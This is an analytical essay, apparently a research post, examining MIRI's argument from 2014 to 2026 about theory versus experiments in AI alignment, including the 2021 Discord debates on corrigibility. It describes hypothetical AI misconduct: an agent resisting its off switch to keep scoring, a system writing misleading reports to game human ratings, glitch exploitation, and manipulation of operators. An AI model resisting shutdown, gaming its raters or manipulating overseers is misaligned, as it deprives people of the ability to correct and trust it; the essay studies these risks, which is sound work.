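MIRI kept its main beliefs from 2014 when its vocabulary changed. It still thought that people had to understand an advanced AI before they could trust it, that ordinary research would not supply this understanding by itself, and that work should start before anyone had built such an AI. Soares told readers who were not excited by logical induction that they probably would not like the new work either. MIRI's demands on developers were, if anything, more detailed. In 2017 it wanted them to be able to account for what all the advanced computation in their system was doing, and to check every basic assumption behind their case for its safety.

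MIRI relaxed its requirements for the form of the theory. The 2014 agenda had called for a formal understanding of the problem. Soares still wanted precision in 2018, but he wrote that most of his colleagues did not expect solutions to alignment to be nearly as compact as Maxwell's equations. riceissa took the non-mathematical examples in the update as a sign that MIRI's case did not depend on an exact theory. On this reading, the case was for deconfusion rather than for building an agent from a precise specification. In a comment on riceissa's post, Bensinger found both descriptions roughly right. He expected the mathematics to improve people's informal descriptions of reasoning as well.

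Making deconfusion the goal makes the argument harder to refute, because someone who doubts that intelligence has exact laws can still want clearer concepts. Richard Ngo, who had such doubts, wrote in the same discussion that he was very excited about deconfusion, but would rather pursue it with more cognitive science and less mathematics and logic. Rohin Shah agreed that it had been important to clear up the idea that people could just unplug a dangerous AI, since that concerns AI safety directly, but he thought MIRI's mathematics at the time was too far removed from real systems to help in the same way. Once an exact theory was no longer required, MIRI needed a separate reason to think that proving theorems was the best way to clarify concepts.

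The new aim also made progress harder to see, because it is much easier to check whether a theorem is correct than whether its authors are less confused. Soares admitted that a successful result of this kind usually sounds obvious once stated, and that his own papers poorly explained what had confused him beforehand. He wrote that outsiders would have to detect the progress mostly through abstract arguments "supported only weakly" by demonstrations. *2018 AI safety literature review and charity*, a guide for donors, found MIRI's work hard to judge independently because it was so abstract and seldom had an immediate application.

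Soares listed among the drawbacks of non-disclosure that it would also make it harder for donors to know whether the work deserved support. He mentioned, for instance, that he had stumbled on a solution to the original tiling agents problem, and promised a paper "soon. Or, at least, eventually." An institute with important secrets and one with no results would both publish little, so donors could infer almost nothing from MIRI's silence.

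The new aim was also in some tension with MIRI's sense of urgency. A participant in the discussion of *Embedded Agents*, the opening part of the 2018 series, described the research as building up "a mountain of understanding" and thought it was more likely to help if advanced AI was far off. Soares wrote that haste was essential and hoped the engineers would speed up the work.

In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares reported that the search for an alternative to gradient descent had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. He did not know whether it had failed because MIRI had carried it out badly, because the problem was too hard, or because the underlying theory was wrong. The last explanation would have counted against MIRI's ideas much more than the first, but most of the work was still private, so outside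 researchers could not find out which was true. Research on embedded agency continued, and that year Garrabrant published a new framework in which the boundary between an agent and its environment depends on how one chooses to divide up the situation.

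## Did MIRI say experiments would be useless, or only not enough?

MIRI's researchers said that experiments would not be enough. None of their main texts from 2014 to 2018 contains the claim that experiments would be useless, and several contradict it. But MIRI did not expect much from the experiments of the time, and some of its researchers, especially Yudkowsky and Soares, thought that work on existing AI systems would reveal little about how to align a superhuman one.

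### Six claims of different strength

The table lists six claims about theory or experiments, roughly from weakest to strongest, each with the closest statement from 2014–2018. It is easy to move from one claim to a stronger one without noticing.

| Claim | Closest statement | Source |
|---|---|---|
| A theory would help | It would make aligned systems "drastically easier" to design | Soares and Fallenstein, 2014 |
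| Tests alone cannot justify trust in a superhuman agent | Testing is "essential, but not sufficient" | Soares for MIRI, 2015 |
| Some theory must come before the machine | It is "crucial that the theory come first" | Soares and Fallenstein, 2014 |
| People probably could not align a system built without the theory | It is "unlikely that such systems could be aligned" | Soares and Fallenstein, 2014 |
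| Experiments on present systems teach little about superhuman ones | Even after major progress on robustness, a similar but advanced AI would be "too opaque to align in practice" | Nate Soares, 2018 |
| Experiments are useless | None | |

The order is only rough because half of the claims are about theory and half are about experiments. Someone who thinks people could not align a system without a theory must also think a theory would help, but may consider experiments worthless, useful or indispensable. So the demand that theory come first is not evidence for the strong reading, although it is probably the line that most suggests it.

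Soares's 2015 statement is the clearest support for the weak reading. He wanted people to understand how a powerful search process worked "in addition to empirical test data", and he acknowledged that trial and error with neural networks had led to many useful applications. He also wanted unusually high confidence in a superintelligent agent before anyone began testing it online. Running such an agent in the real world is the most informative test but also the most dangerous, so people would need other grounds for confidence first.

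### What changed between the agenda's two versions

Soares and Fallenstein reworded several of these claims for the 2017 version of their agenda:

| 2014 | 2017 |
|---|---|
| It is crucial that "the theory" come first | It is crucial that "certain theoretical insights" come first |
| Progress would make aligned systems "drastically easier" to design | "Markedly easier" |
| Without designs for smarter-than-human systems, it is "difficult if not impossible" to begin the work of aligning real ones | The same, but only for "most of" that work |
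| Research done now will make it easier to design aligned systems | Aligned systems have "theoretical prerequisites" that misaligned ones do not |
| Systems built from poorly understood heuristics might become superintelligent, but people probably could not align them | The same |

The change to "certain theoretical insights" matters most. If "the theory" has to come first, developers must wait for a more or less complete account of reasoning and decision-making. Under the later wording, they might need only a few insights, such as why an agent that maximises its reward signal would seize control of the signal. The change from "drastically" to "markedly" affects only the size of the expected benefit.

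But the revision also made one claim stronger. "Prerequisites" is a stronger word than anything in the sentence it replaced, because something can make a job easier without being necessary for it. Soares and Fallenstein also kept their claim about poorly understood systems, which is the agenda's most pessimistic claim about theory. Readers who remember only the softer phrases will underestimate how much of the 2014 position survived.

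The two versions hardly differ on experiments. In both, MIRI wrote that good behaviour in tests is not sufficient and that "additional work is necessary", which assumes that people will run the tests. The only change that bears on the strong reading is the small concession about "most of" the practical work. In 2014, MIRI doubted that anyone could start to align real smarter-than-human systems before there were designs for them. By 2017, it allowed that people could start some of this work. MIRI had begun its own machine learning research by then, which may be the reason, though it did not give one.

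### The best case for the strong reading

The most dismissive remarks about testing come from just before the agenda. On 27 October 2013, Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser met Holden Karnofsky, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei to discuss MIRI's strategy. Karnofsky later ran Open Philanthropy, and the other two advised it on MIRI's work. In January, MIRI (2014) published a summary of their disagreements, with most of Yudkowsky's positions in his own words. He rejected the idea of watching an AI behave well and then "trying to apply statistical guarantees directly to that series of surface observations".

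Yudkowsky was blunter in the conversation itself, which MIRI (2014) released as an edited and partly paraphrased transcript. When Steinhardt suggested that he wanted some kind of theorem-prover instead of statistical tests, Yudkowsky replied that he did not believe such tests "can even get you up to 90%" confidence that a superintelligence would work. He argued that anyone who could reach 90% could almost certainly reach 99.99999% with slightly more effort.

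By the rule of three, about 30 tests without a failure show, with 95% confidence, that a system fails less than 10% of the time. Lowering that limit to one in ten million takes about 30 million such tests, which is feasible for a program that runs quickly in a simulation. So if a team cannot get beyond 90%, the reason is probably that its tests do not resemble the system's eventual use, rather than that it has run too few. In that case, the tests do not justify 90% either.

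Yudkowsky also worried about an AI that rewrites itself. Suppose each change has an independent one-in-1,000 chance of damaging the AI's goals. After 1,000 changes, the chance that the goals are still intact is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. He therefore wanted something as reliable as mathematical proof at the core of self-modification. He expected the AI to reason about the outside world with probabilities rather than proofs.

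Steinhardt and Amodei doubted that dangerous failures would appear only with superintelligence. Steinhardt pointed out that the world changes constantly, so an AI that could not cope with change would break down much earlier. Yudkowsky answered that this is true of an AI's beliefs but not of its values. An AI that believes things fall upward will make bad predictions, and it will either correct the belief or stop working. "Reality bites back," as he put it. But an AI that wants people to smile, when its programmers wanted them to be happy, can predict everything correctly, so nothing it observes will show that it has the wrong goal.

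This is a good reason to expect experiments to expose incompetence more easily than bad goals. But programmers can also correct the AI when they see behaviour they did not want, so experiments can expose some bad goals too. Yudkowsky allowed for this when he said the AI in his example would seem to behave well only as far as the programmers could tell, "given their tools for rendering the internals of the AI transparent", which means they would notice more with better tools.

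Other parts of the conversation don't fit the strong reading well. Muehlhauser compared MIRI's aim to sending a robot to Mars, for which engineers test some parts, prove properties of others and install spare hardware. He said testing was part of the work, although less useful for a superintelligence because its circumstances would change so much. Yudkowsky was "basically happy" to put a trained vision system inside a safe AI, provided that people understood the learning algorithm and the system did not make decisions. When Steinhardt asked why he thought weak and superintelligent systems posed fundamentally different problems, Yudkowsky said that at a deep enough level the problems were similar, "which is why there's any hope whatsoever". If so, experiments on weak systems could teach people something about strong ones, as long as the experiments concerned features that both share.

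Soares later made two comparable remarks. In the winter of 2014–15, he replied to an early reader of the agenda that work on existing systems did not have a high chance of being relevant, and in 2018 he made the remark about opacity. Both concern how useful such work would be, not just who should do it, so readers who concluded that MIRI expected little from near-term experiments had understood him correctly.

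Neither remark implies that experiments would be useless. Work without a high chance of being relevant may still have some chance, and the 2018 remark was about research on robustness, not about experiments designed to make systems less opaque.

The 2018 strategy update also contains evidence for the weak reading. In it, Nate Soares called 2018 an unusually easy time to look for a theory of alignment "in dialog with practical AI methods that are beginning to work". He said that if deep learning was already close to general AI, most of the potential value of MIRI's work would come from applying it directly to systems based on deep learning. In a footnote, he allowed that the easiest way to an AI that people could align might be through descendants of gradient descent. These remarks would be hard to explain if he thought nobody could learn anything useful from such systems. By then, MIRI was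 also running its own software experiments to test its theoretical ideas.

### An agenda for machine learning

In 2016 half of MIRI's research team began working on machine learning. In an online question session that October, MIRI (2016) said the team had chosen its topics by asking what research they would do if they knew that general AI would be possible in about twenty years, with technology much like deep learning. Jessica Taylor made a similar assumption in a talk that year, published as MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*. She called it plausible that future general AI would share many qualities with present-day machine learning.

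One topic in Taylor and colleagues' agenda is ambiguous training examples. They repeat a story from the computer scientist Tom Dietterich, whose laboratory had trained a program to tell kinds of bugs apart on microscope slides. The program was remarkably accurate, but it was using the size of the bubbles in the slides, which differed because the laboratory had made the slides for each kind on different days. Taylor and colleagues wanted a system that would detect when its examples fitted two explanations and ask a person which was right.

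An existing method called "knows what it knows" learning can do this in simple cases. The system keeps every rule that fits the examples so far. It answers only when all the rules agree, and otherwise asks a person. If the person's answers are reliable, each one eliminates at least one rule, so a system that starts with N rules asks at most N − 1 questions. If the two rules are "go by the bug" and "go by the bubbles", one answer about a slide on which they disagree is enough to decide between them.

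If the correct rule is in the original set, such a system never makes a mistake, even with slides unlike any it has seen. MIRI wanted this kind of guarantee because it does not require the tests to resemble later use. But nobody can be sure that the set contains the correct rule when the task is complicated, and researchers knew efficient versions of the method only for simple kinds of rule. To extend it to neural networks, they would have needed new mathematics and then experiments to find out whether the result worked.

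Taylor and colleagues also required any solution to work for systems far more capable than those of 2016. They considered a solution unsatisfactory in the long term if it depended on the system not knowing some discoverable fact or not thinking of some strategy. Suppose a program learns to play a video game for points, and the game has a glitch that gives unlimited points. A weak program plays properly because it has not found the glitch, but a stronger one finds it and stops playing as intended.

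The condition therefore makes some experiments more informative than others. The weak program's good behaviour is little evidence of how stronger programs would behave, but the strong program's misuse of the glitch is much better evidence, because an even stronger program could presumably find the glitch too. On this view, experiments on present systems are useful, but they are better at revealing problems than at showing that a method is safe.

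Taylor and colleagues compared their agenda with *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 proposal for experiments on practical safety problems in modern machine learning. All four of the technical advisers who assessed MIRI for Open Philanthropy had helped to write that proposal. Taylor and colleagues considered both it and MIRI's 2014 agenda valuable because they expected alignment "to demand theoretical and applied research". In October, MIRI said it was "really happy" with the proposal and mentioned its own contribution to OpenAI Gym, a collection of tasks for training and comparing learning programs.

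The strongest evidence against reading MIRI as saying experiments would be useless is that it assigned half its researchers to machine learning. Politeness towards a funder's advisers might explain the praise, but not that decision. Still, the researchers' agenda was quite theoretical, and MIRI dropped it after two of its four authors left, so the decision doesn't show that experiments were ever central to MIRI's plans.

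The October answers also show how much views varied within MIRI. One researcher said it would be hard to think about alignment at all without thinking about how to train learning systems using feedback. Another doubted that developers would be able to prove anything substantial about how well a general AI would work in practice, and expected them to get "some decent statistical guarantees". This may be closer to Yudkowsky's 2013 position than it sounds, because he said he would gladly accept a statistical guarantee with enough nines, though he did not think that tests of behaviour could provide one.

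### Useless, or somebody else's job?

MIRI's decision not to do some kind of research is only weak evidence that it thought the research worthless. In 2015 Soares presented MIRI's narrow focus as a very small team's choice to specialise. MIRI did not study how to make digital copies of human brains safe, but he wrote that he strongly endorsed research programmes that did. In October 2016 he described MIRI's strategy as "do research that we think others won't do".

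This strategy can favour a less important problem. Suppose machine learning experiments are ten times as important as the theory of logical uncertainty, but a hundred times as many people work on them. If the value of adding a researcher is roughly proportional to a problem's importance divided by the number of people already working on it, the next researcher will do ten times as much good in logical uncertainty. Someone could therefore spend a career on logical uncertainty while believing the experiments matter more.

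Soares gave this kind of reason for leaving work like double Q-learning to other researchers. He called such work "a good place to focus efforts" and did not say it was irrelevant to safety.

The division of labour was only part of the reason MIRI left most experiments to others. MIRI expected them to get done anyway, but it also thought they would contribute less to aligning a superhuman system than better theory would. In MIRI's 2015 account of its approach, Soares treated most deep learning research as less of a priority for alignment, and the truth of his 2018 remark about robustness does not depend on who does the work.

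### Where experiments came in Yudkowsky's plan

In his 2016 email, Yudkowsky expected work on an AI's off switch to start with recognising the problem, move to a solution that assumes unlimited computing power, and eventually reach one that works in practice "with whatever machine learning techniques are used, come the day".

Nobody could complete this last stage without trying things on real systems, so the plan includes experiments. The word "whatever" means that Yudkowsky planned to fit the solution to the methods developers were using, even if MIRI would have chosen different ones. Soares also hoped for a change in the kind of AI that came first, but Yudkowsky's plan did not depend on that.

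Still, experiments have a very small role in the plan until the theory exists. Yudkowsky expected much of the benefit to come from the early stages, when more people understand that there is a problem. For example, a student who has seen Stuart Armstrong's first proposal for the off switch fail will know not to build an AI without fixing it. He added that this benefit does not depend on complex mathematics.

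If a simple trained agent disabled its own off switch in an experiment, students would learn much the same lesson as they would from a theoretical proposal, and perhaps more of them would believe it. Yudkowsky did not rule out such experiments in his email, but he left them out of his plan, and someone who followed the plan closely would probably start experimenting later than they should.

### If the theory is necessary

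Even if MIRI was right that nobody can align a superhuman agent without a theory of agency, experiments could still be useful, because people may need both. If T is the chance that they find the theory in time, E is the chance that their experimental work is good enough, and the two are independent, then the chance that they get both is T × E.

If better experiments would raise E from 40% to 60%, they would raise the chance of success from 20% to 30% when T is 50%, but only from 0.8% to 1.2% when T is 2%. Someone who thinks both are necessary but sees hardly any prospect of a theory will therefore see little to gain from experiments. That person may sound like someone who holds the strong reading, that experiments are useless, but unlike them would value experiments much more if the theory made progress. Likewise, a theory is worth little to anyone who expects the experimental work to fail.

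MIRI's argument is also compatible with people making present systems behave. It is about agents that can make plans their designers could not imagine, and about mistakes that nobody can undo. A program that answers customers' questions politely and accurately involves neither, so its success does not contradict any claim in MIRI's agenda. Misbehaviour in a weak system supports those claims only if the fault is likely to persist or get worse as systems become more capable, as when a system exploits a glitch to score points.

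## What did the 2021 conversations add to the argument?

By 2021 MIRI's leaders no longer had a line of research they expected to succeed, but they still believed the argument behind their earlier research. That autumn Yudkowsky and Soares restated it in online chats with people who disagreed with them. They still thought experiments could not be enough, and they had become much more confident that everything people were trying would fail.

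### Chats in place of an agenda

MIRI set up Discord channels to work through disagreements about advanced AI. Ngo and Yudkowsky talked first, on 5 and 8 September 2021, with Soares as moderator. Paul Christiano, Rohin Shah, Holden Karnofsky, Rob Bensinger and several others joined later conversations. MIRI published the transcripts almost unedited, along with the participants' summaries of one another's views and corrections to those summaries. On 11 November MIRI also released a group chat from early September, in which everyone except Yudkowsky was anonymous by default. The last transcript, between Shah and Yudkowsky, appeared on 2 March 2022.

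When Shah drafted a newsletter item about Yudkowsky's "main argument", Yudkowsky asked people not to use that phrase unless he had used it himself. "These are answers that I customized for Richard Ngo's questions," he wrote, and he would have emphasised different points in answer to other questions. Shah asked whether the argument was central to his view, one of several independent arguments, or something he seldom thought about. Shah offered to call it "his argument in this particular dialogue" if Yudkowsky couldn't say.

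Given this objection, the space a topic takes up in the 2021 transcripts is weak evidence of how important it was to Yudkowsky, then or earlier. He said he talked longest about whatever the other person had got stuck on. In 2008 that was self-improving AI, because the economist Robin Hanson doubted its importance. By 2021 it was goal-directed reasoning, because people in the effective altruism movement found that hard to accept. Yudkowsky said he would have been explaining different things if Yann LeCun had been running the movement.

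### Red cars and blue cars

Ngo hoped that AI systems could do much of the alignment research before they became dangerous. He thought they might come to understand the world better than people do while being much less inclined to pursue large goals over long periods. This was because developers could train an AI on mathematics and science, whereas humans evolved by surviving and competing. GPT-3, a language model OpenAI had released the year before, could already do some reasoning and showed little sign of pursuing goals.

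Yudkowsky replied that very different hard problems require much of the same machinery. A system trained to drive red cars very well will also be able to drive blue ones, because the tasks are so similar. He thought that doing science, designing tiny machines and taking over the world all involved searching through possible actions for those that lead to a high-scoring result. Natural selection rewarded people for chipping handaxes and outwitting rivals, and the resulting abilities were also enough to build nuclear power stations, which it had never rewarded.

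He called this shared structure "coherence". Soares illustrated it with a plan that trades five oranges for two apples and then two apples for four oranges. Each round loses an orange, so the plan works against itself. A plan that avoids such waste behaves as if it had consistent preferences, even if nobody gave an explicit goal to the system that produced it. Soares compared a plan whose parts all work together to a laser. He was worried because the mathematics does not determine what goal such a plan serves.

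Ngo suggested a planner that only answers hypothetical questions. Yudkowsky thought this might be slightly safer, but said it would produce the same dangerous plan if someone described the real world to it as a hypothetical. Ngo then asked whether training could produce a system that spent 99% of its time on the task and 1% on manipulating the people who would carry out the plan. Yudkowsky answered that a system able to design nanomachines would be lethal if it spent 1% of its time thinking about how to kill its operators.

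Ngo also thought that an agent trained on tasks lasting hours or days might lose track of what it was doing over a month. Yudkowsky recalled a language model that was trained on passages of about 380 tokens (pieces of words) and then worked on passages of about 4,000. Another tenfold increase would not have surprised him.

He thought some capabilities could come without the dangerous machinery. A system might become superhuman at proving theorems by combining memorised patterns with a search that people had designed. He said he would switch to research on theorem proving at once if a computer-checked proof could save the world. People might also safely design nanomachines with a successor to AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's protein-folding program, if that were the same kind of problem as predicting how proteins fold, but he did not believe it was. He thought the first developers of advanced AI would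 have to use it for a pivotal act that stopped everyone else from building dangerous AI, and he knew of no such act that a narrow system could perform.

Someone can therefore accept the comparison with cars and still reject Yudkowsky's conclusion, if the tasks that matter need less general ability than he supposed. The comparison also does not show how much research and conquest have in common. He admitted that he had had little success explaining this, and thought people might need to work through exercises that he did not know how to write.

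Ngo also objected more broadly that Yudkowsky relied too heavily on one abstraction, as he had with self-improvement in 2008. Deep learning had since made AI far more capable without self-improvement. Yudkowsky later replied that his old argument could still be right about a later stage, and that other things had happened first. Ngo answered that a prediction then needs the extra premise that nothing else will happen first, and Yudkowsky agreed. Yudkowsky's prediction about goal-directed search needs the same premise.

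In a later session, Ngo asked Yudkowsky about GPT-3, which Yudkowsky had described as a mass of memorised shallow patterns. Yudkowsky granted that GPT-3 was some evidence for his opponents' view, but it did not convince him that the same design would reach human level with 3 × 10^14 parameters, about 1,700 times as many as GPT-3 had.

### What carries over when an AI gets stronger

In his November conversation with Yudkowsky, Shah described a system that learns from people's ratings of its replies to emails and tweets while it is still too weak to fool the raters or do much harm. A more capable version later has to behave well while designing nanomachines, a task nobody could safely let it practise. Shah was not confident either way about whether it would. He used the car comparison to make the opposite point, that a robot trained only on blue cars may be perfectly good at driving red ones.

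Yudkowsky accepted that what a mind learns in one setting can carry over to a very different one, since humans evolved on the savannah and have been to space. But he wrote, "I expect the optimization to generalize and the corrigibility to fail," meaning that the system's skill at reaching goals would carry over but its willingness to accept correction would not. MIRI's earlier writing about testing had mostly argued that good behaviour might not last, whereas Yudkowsky predicted which part would fail. In *AGI Ruin*, the following June, he made the more general claim that once capabilities start to generalise far, they generalise further than alignment does.

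Soares attributed the difference to training, arguing that nearly every task rewards general methods for getting results, so the system practises them constantly, while most of those tasks don't involve what people ultimately want. Shah replied that a lot of human values are implicit in internet text, and that people's ratings are fairly closely connected to those values. A system that already understood human concepts might need only a little training to start acting on the right ones.

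He also complained that some of Yudkowsky's answers were circular. He had asked why a capable system would have a bad goal, but the answers explained why a system with a bad goal would be dangerous. Yudkowsky had run out of energy by then, but he returned to the question in February 2022. He gave the example of human evolution again and added that the ratings are a problem because they come from people who make systematic mistakes.

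Suppose readers would rate an honest report 8, which is what it is worth to them, and a misleading report 10, though it is worth only 3. A system that had learned to predict ratings perfectly and cared only about them would write the misleading report. Better learning would not help, because the misleading report really does get the higher rating. The diamond-making machine that tampers with its counter has the same fault. This is a strong argument against making ratings an AI's only goal, but it does not show that training on ratings will produce such a goal. A system that merely learned to be roughly helpful might never look for the raters' mistakes.

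Yudkowsky's pessimism about correction came partly from MIRI's own failures. An agent that expects a score of 10 if it keeps running and 0 if someone switches it off has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off. If its designers raise the score for being switched off to 12, it has a reason to get someone to switch it off. Soares said that various attempts to fix this had left the agent with bad incentives or absurd beliefs, such as a willingness to bet at terrible odds that nobody would use the switch. MIRI had wanted to show that the conflict between accepting correction and planning effectively was only superficial, but "we failed," he wrote.

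The 2021 conversations concluded that there is a fundamental conflict between carrying out a plan and allowing shutdown. A plan that works in the real world has to overcome obstacles, and someone reaching for the off switch is an obstacle. Soares compared the AI to a laser that must refocus in fog and redirect itself around mirrors, but must not do so when its owners put the fog and mirrors there.

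Shah thought MIRI had made the problem harder by starting with a system that had a fixed goal and trying to impose correction from outside. He mentioned cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which an agent is unsure what people want and treats their behaviour as evidence about it. The agent asks questions and avoids irreversible steps while it is unsure. Yudkowsky and Soares replied that it stops accepting correction once it is sure. That does no harm if the agent has learned the right thing, but people want an AI to accept correction in case it hasn't. By the end they all agreed that an agent can consistently try to learn what people want, and that nobody knew how to make sure it learned correctly.

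MIRI's failed attempts are good evidence that the problem is hard for an agent that maximises an expected score, but weaker evidence about trained systems, which may not maximise anything so neatly. Yudkowsky expected trained systems to get closer to that ideal as they became more capable, and this part of his case depends on that claim about coherence.

### A theory that comes too late

Yudkowsky told Ngo that even if things went well socially, a few groups would be the only ones with advanced AI for three months to two years before too many others had it. Anyone who began looking for a theory only after getting advanced AI would have to finish within that time.

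Yudkowsky thought alignment was possible. He imagined a textbook from 100 years in the future that contained only simple methods that really work. With it, people could build any sort of superintelligence they liked, even one that believed 2 + 2 = 5. His example of such a method was the rectified linear unit, a simple function that replaced a more complicated one in neural networks. It was easy to use but took decades of research to find. He told Shah that optimists about alignment were like alchemists who want one metal to combine the shine of gold, the hardness of steel and the ability of flesh to heal. Someone who understood materials might eventually make something similar, but not if they needed "the magic sword in 2 years".

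Shah asked whether Yudkowsky also believed that work on systems people could still control would teach them "approximately nothing" about a superintelligence. Yudkowsky rejected this view, which is very close to the strong reading of MIRI's earlier claims. "It's not that early failures tell you nothing," he wrote. The researchers who hoped to make great progress on AI over one summer at Dartmouth in the 1950s learned from their failure that the problem was harder than they had thought, but not how to solve it the following year. *AGI Ruin* states more exactly that people can gather all sorts of information from weaker systems but cannot learn from a mistake that kills everyone.

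Yudkowsky also wanted to see some experiments. Redwood Research, a new alignment group, was training a system to recognise violence in text written by GPT-3. He hoped the group could then test it on very different text and find out what it had learned instead of "violence". In the group chat, Yudkowsky said he had a few ideas for machine learning but no trusted team that could try them in private. He told Shah that if somebody tested 60 of his ideas for making networks more transparent, about three would work, at the usual success rate of 5%, and he did not think that would be enough.

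Soares was more dismissive of work on existing systems. He expected a "phase shift" once AI could make plans deep enough to be dangerous, and thought the real difficulties would come after it. He said he was putting almost none of his effort into aligning the shallower systems of the time, because he expected that to be "far from sufficient". He said the situation could change if there were a fairly long period in which AI was advanced but not yet dangerous, so that people could study it and prepare.

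Christiano's disagreement with Yudkowsky bears on whether researchers could test their methods on systems only slightly weaker than the dangerous ones. Their discussion began on 14 September with Christiano's essay on how fast AI would take off, and MIRI published that exchange on 22 November. When they talked again on 20 September, Christiano argued that AlphaGo had been less of a jump than Yudkowsky thought. He said it could improve so much on earlier Go programs because people had invested very little in them. If large jumps happen mainly in neglected fields, a heavily funded field should advance more evenly, and researchers could run such tests. Progress would also have to be slow, because researchers who need a year to learn from each new system gain little if the dangerous one arrives six months later.

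### How the case had changed

Most of what Yudkowsky and Soares said in 2021 has a counterpart in MIRI's earlier texts:

| Subject | 2014–2018 | 2021–2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directed reasoning | It will probably arise in learned parts that nobody understands | Training on hard enough problems finds it by default |
| Stronger systems | Good behaviour in tests may not last | Skill will carry over, but acceptance of correction will not |
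| The off switch | An open problem with a partial solution | Repeated failures suggest a deep conflict |
| Experiments | Essential, but not sufficient | Informative, but they will not yield a solution in time |
| The theory | Soares hopes to have its unbounded form within five years | Neither he nor Yudkowsky knows where to look |

The 2021 conversations added a confident expectation of failure. In 2014 Soares and Fallenstein called it "unlikely" that anyone could align a system built from poorly understood parts. In 2021 Ngo asked Yudkowsky how likely it was that people would be saved by a miracle, Yudkowsky's term for a favourable surprise that his model did not predict. Yudkowsky said less than 10%, largely because people seemed too unprepared to take advantage of one.

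Shah found this confidence the most confusing part of MIRI's view. He accepted many of the individual points as reasons nobody could guarantee safety, but not as reasons to expect near-certain death. A method with a 50% chance of working, for example, offers no guarantee but doesn't make death nearly certain. He thought training might produce a good enough goal without much effort, and partial solutions could raise the level of intelligence at which AI became lethal, perhaps by enough.

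Yudkowsky answered that rockets tend to explode unless engineers prevent it in every part of the design, and that surprises about powerful technology are rarely pleasant. He expected optimists to become pessimists as their ideas failed. Shah offered to bet on that, then withdrew the offer when he realised that the failure Yudkowsky had in mind would kill everyone. Ngo reported that the debate had moved him about 15% of the way towards Yudkowsky's position, mostly because of arguments about how hard it would be for people to coordinate.

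The idea of a sharp change at high capability had become much more prominent by 2021, though it was not new. In 2013 Yudkowsky based his hope on a deep similarity between the problems of weak and superintelligent systems. That similarity is compatible with Soares's phase shift, but it gives a reason to study weak systems, while Soares used the phase shift to explain why he didn't study them.

It is therefore risky to treat the 2021 transcripts as a clearer statement of what MIRI had meant all along. Half of MIRI's research team turned to machine learning in 2016, and in 2018 Soares wanted to develop the theory alongside practical methods, but someone who began with his remark about his own effort might suppose that MIRI had never cared about existing systems. By 2021 he and Yudkowsky had seen GPT-3 and the failure of their own main project, both of which came too late to influence the agenda.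 They also spoke mainly for themselves. Taylor had left, and MIRI's list of participants does not include Garrabrant or Demski, who had written most about the theory since 2018.

Yudkowsky's recollections need similar care. He told Shah that he had written down the idea behind cooperative inverse reinforcement learning in 2001. That may be so, but a dated document is better evidence of what he thought at the time than a chat twenty years later.

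### Why failure did not change their minds

In 2022 Bensinger wrote that Yudkowsky and Soares felt their past alignment research had failed, and that they knew of no new direction promising enough to work on themselves. He later explained that the research had produced some results and that others at MIRI were continuing with it, but that progress was too slow given how soon Yudkowsky and Soares expected advanced AI. He added that neither of them had checked his wording.

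They did not conclude that people could do without a theory, since failing to produce one does not remove the need for it. Bensinger still thought the most likely way to succeed was for developers to understand how their system solved problems and to choose designs that made this possible. He hoped that hundreds of people would try hundreds of approaches, including ones that were unlikely to work but would really help if they did.

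This is consistent, but it makes MIRI's conclusion depend more on its doubts about other approaches. In 2014 a reader could support the agenda without being sure that other approaches would fail, because the theory might be useful anyway. Once Yudkowsky and Soares had given up on finding the theory soon, their case for despair also required the other approaches to fail, and MIRI's lack of success with its own research was not evidence that they would.

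Yudkowsky also hadn't yet settled on the remedy that MIRI later campaigned for. When someone in the group chat suggested stirring up public fear to slow AI research, he asked what purpose a delay of three months or two years would serve "if we all die at the end". He thought a frightened public might push governments to build the technology first.

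## What did the argument imply we would observe, and what has been observed?

Developers in 2026 had no mathematical theory of agency, yet most of their AI systems followed instructions and behaved politely most of the time. How much this counts against each version of MIRI's argument depends on how surprising it would be if that version were true.

On the strong reading, experiments contribute nothing useful to alignment. On the weak reading, people need experiments, but experiments cannot be enough for superhuman agents. A third view is that nobody needs a theory. If the probability of seeing well-behaved models were 0.1 on the strong reading, 0.7 on the weak reading and 0.9 on the third view, someone who started with equal confidence in all three should end up at about 6%, 41% and 53% after seeing such models. The observation would be strong evidence against the first view but would do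 little to distinguish between the other two.

If the models had behaved badly instead, the probabilities would have been 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1, and the odds would have shifted three to one in favour of the weak reading over the no-theory view. With these made-up numbers, bad behaviour is stronger evidence about whether people need a theory than good behaviour is. Ten independent observations of good behaviour, each at odds of nine to seven, would combine to about twelve to one. But successive models from the same company share much of their training, so they are far from independent and the combined evidence would be weaker.

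The real record contains both kinds of behaviour, and it is easier to score if MIRI's argument is split into six implications.

| Implication | Premise that yields it | Do critics expect it too? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Very capable AI arrives without a theory of agency | Good reasoning can arise in parts that nobody designed | Yes |
| 2. Training produces unintended solutions that pass tests | A powerful search finds things its designers did not foresee | Yes |
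| 3. Learned aims differ from intended ones | Training selects behaviour, and different aims can produce the same behaviour | Partly, but many expect the difference to be small |
| 4. Fixes that work on weaker models fail on stronger ones | Stronger systems have more options and can recognise tests | Sometimes, but they expect new fixes to keep up |
| 5. Alignment methods without theory stay unreliable | Without understanding, nobody can tell when good behaviour will stop | For now, but not permanently |
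| 6. Nobody can align a superhuman agent this way | All of the above, plus mistakes that nobody can undo | No |

If MIRI's critics also accept an implication of its argument, confirming that implication gives little support to MIRI's case. The implications that would distinguish MIRI's view from its critics' views are also the hardest to check.

### Capability without theory

Implication 1 has come true. In January 2026, *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* still treated it as an open question which principles determine the kinds of agents that deep reinforcement learning produces. (In reinforcement learning, a system tries things and training makes whatever scored well more likely.) The paper offers part of an answer, but it is far from a theory of the systems companies were selling. It predicted that training would move in stages, from simple behaviour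 that scores far below the best possible to complex behaviour that scores close to it, and reported observing this in a small grid world.

MIRI deserves only modest credit for its predictions. Soares expected in 2017 that developers could build powerful AI without understanding it, but in 2015 he had doubted that deeper neural networks would be enough. Deep learning's progress also weakens the case for the agenda itself. In 2016, Open Philanthropy's advisers thought MIRI's work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within twenty years, and that condition looks much closer to being met now.

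### Passing the test the wrong way

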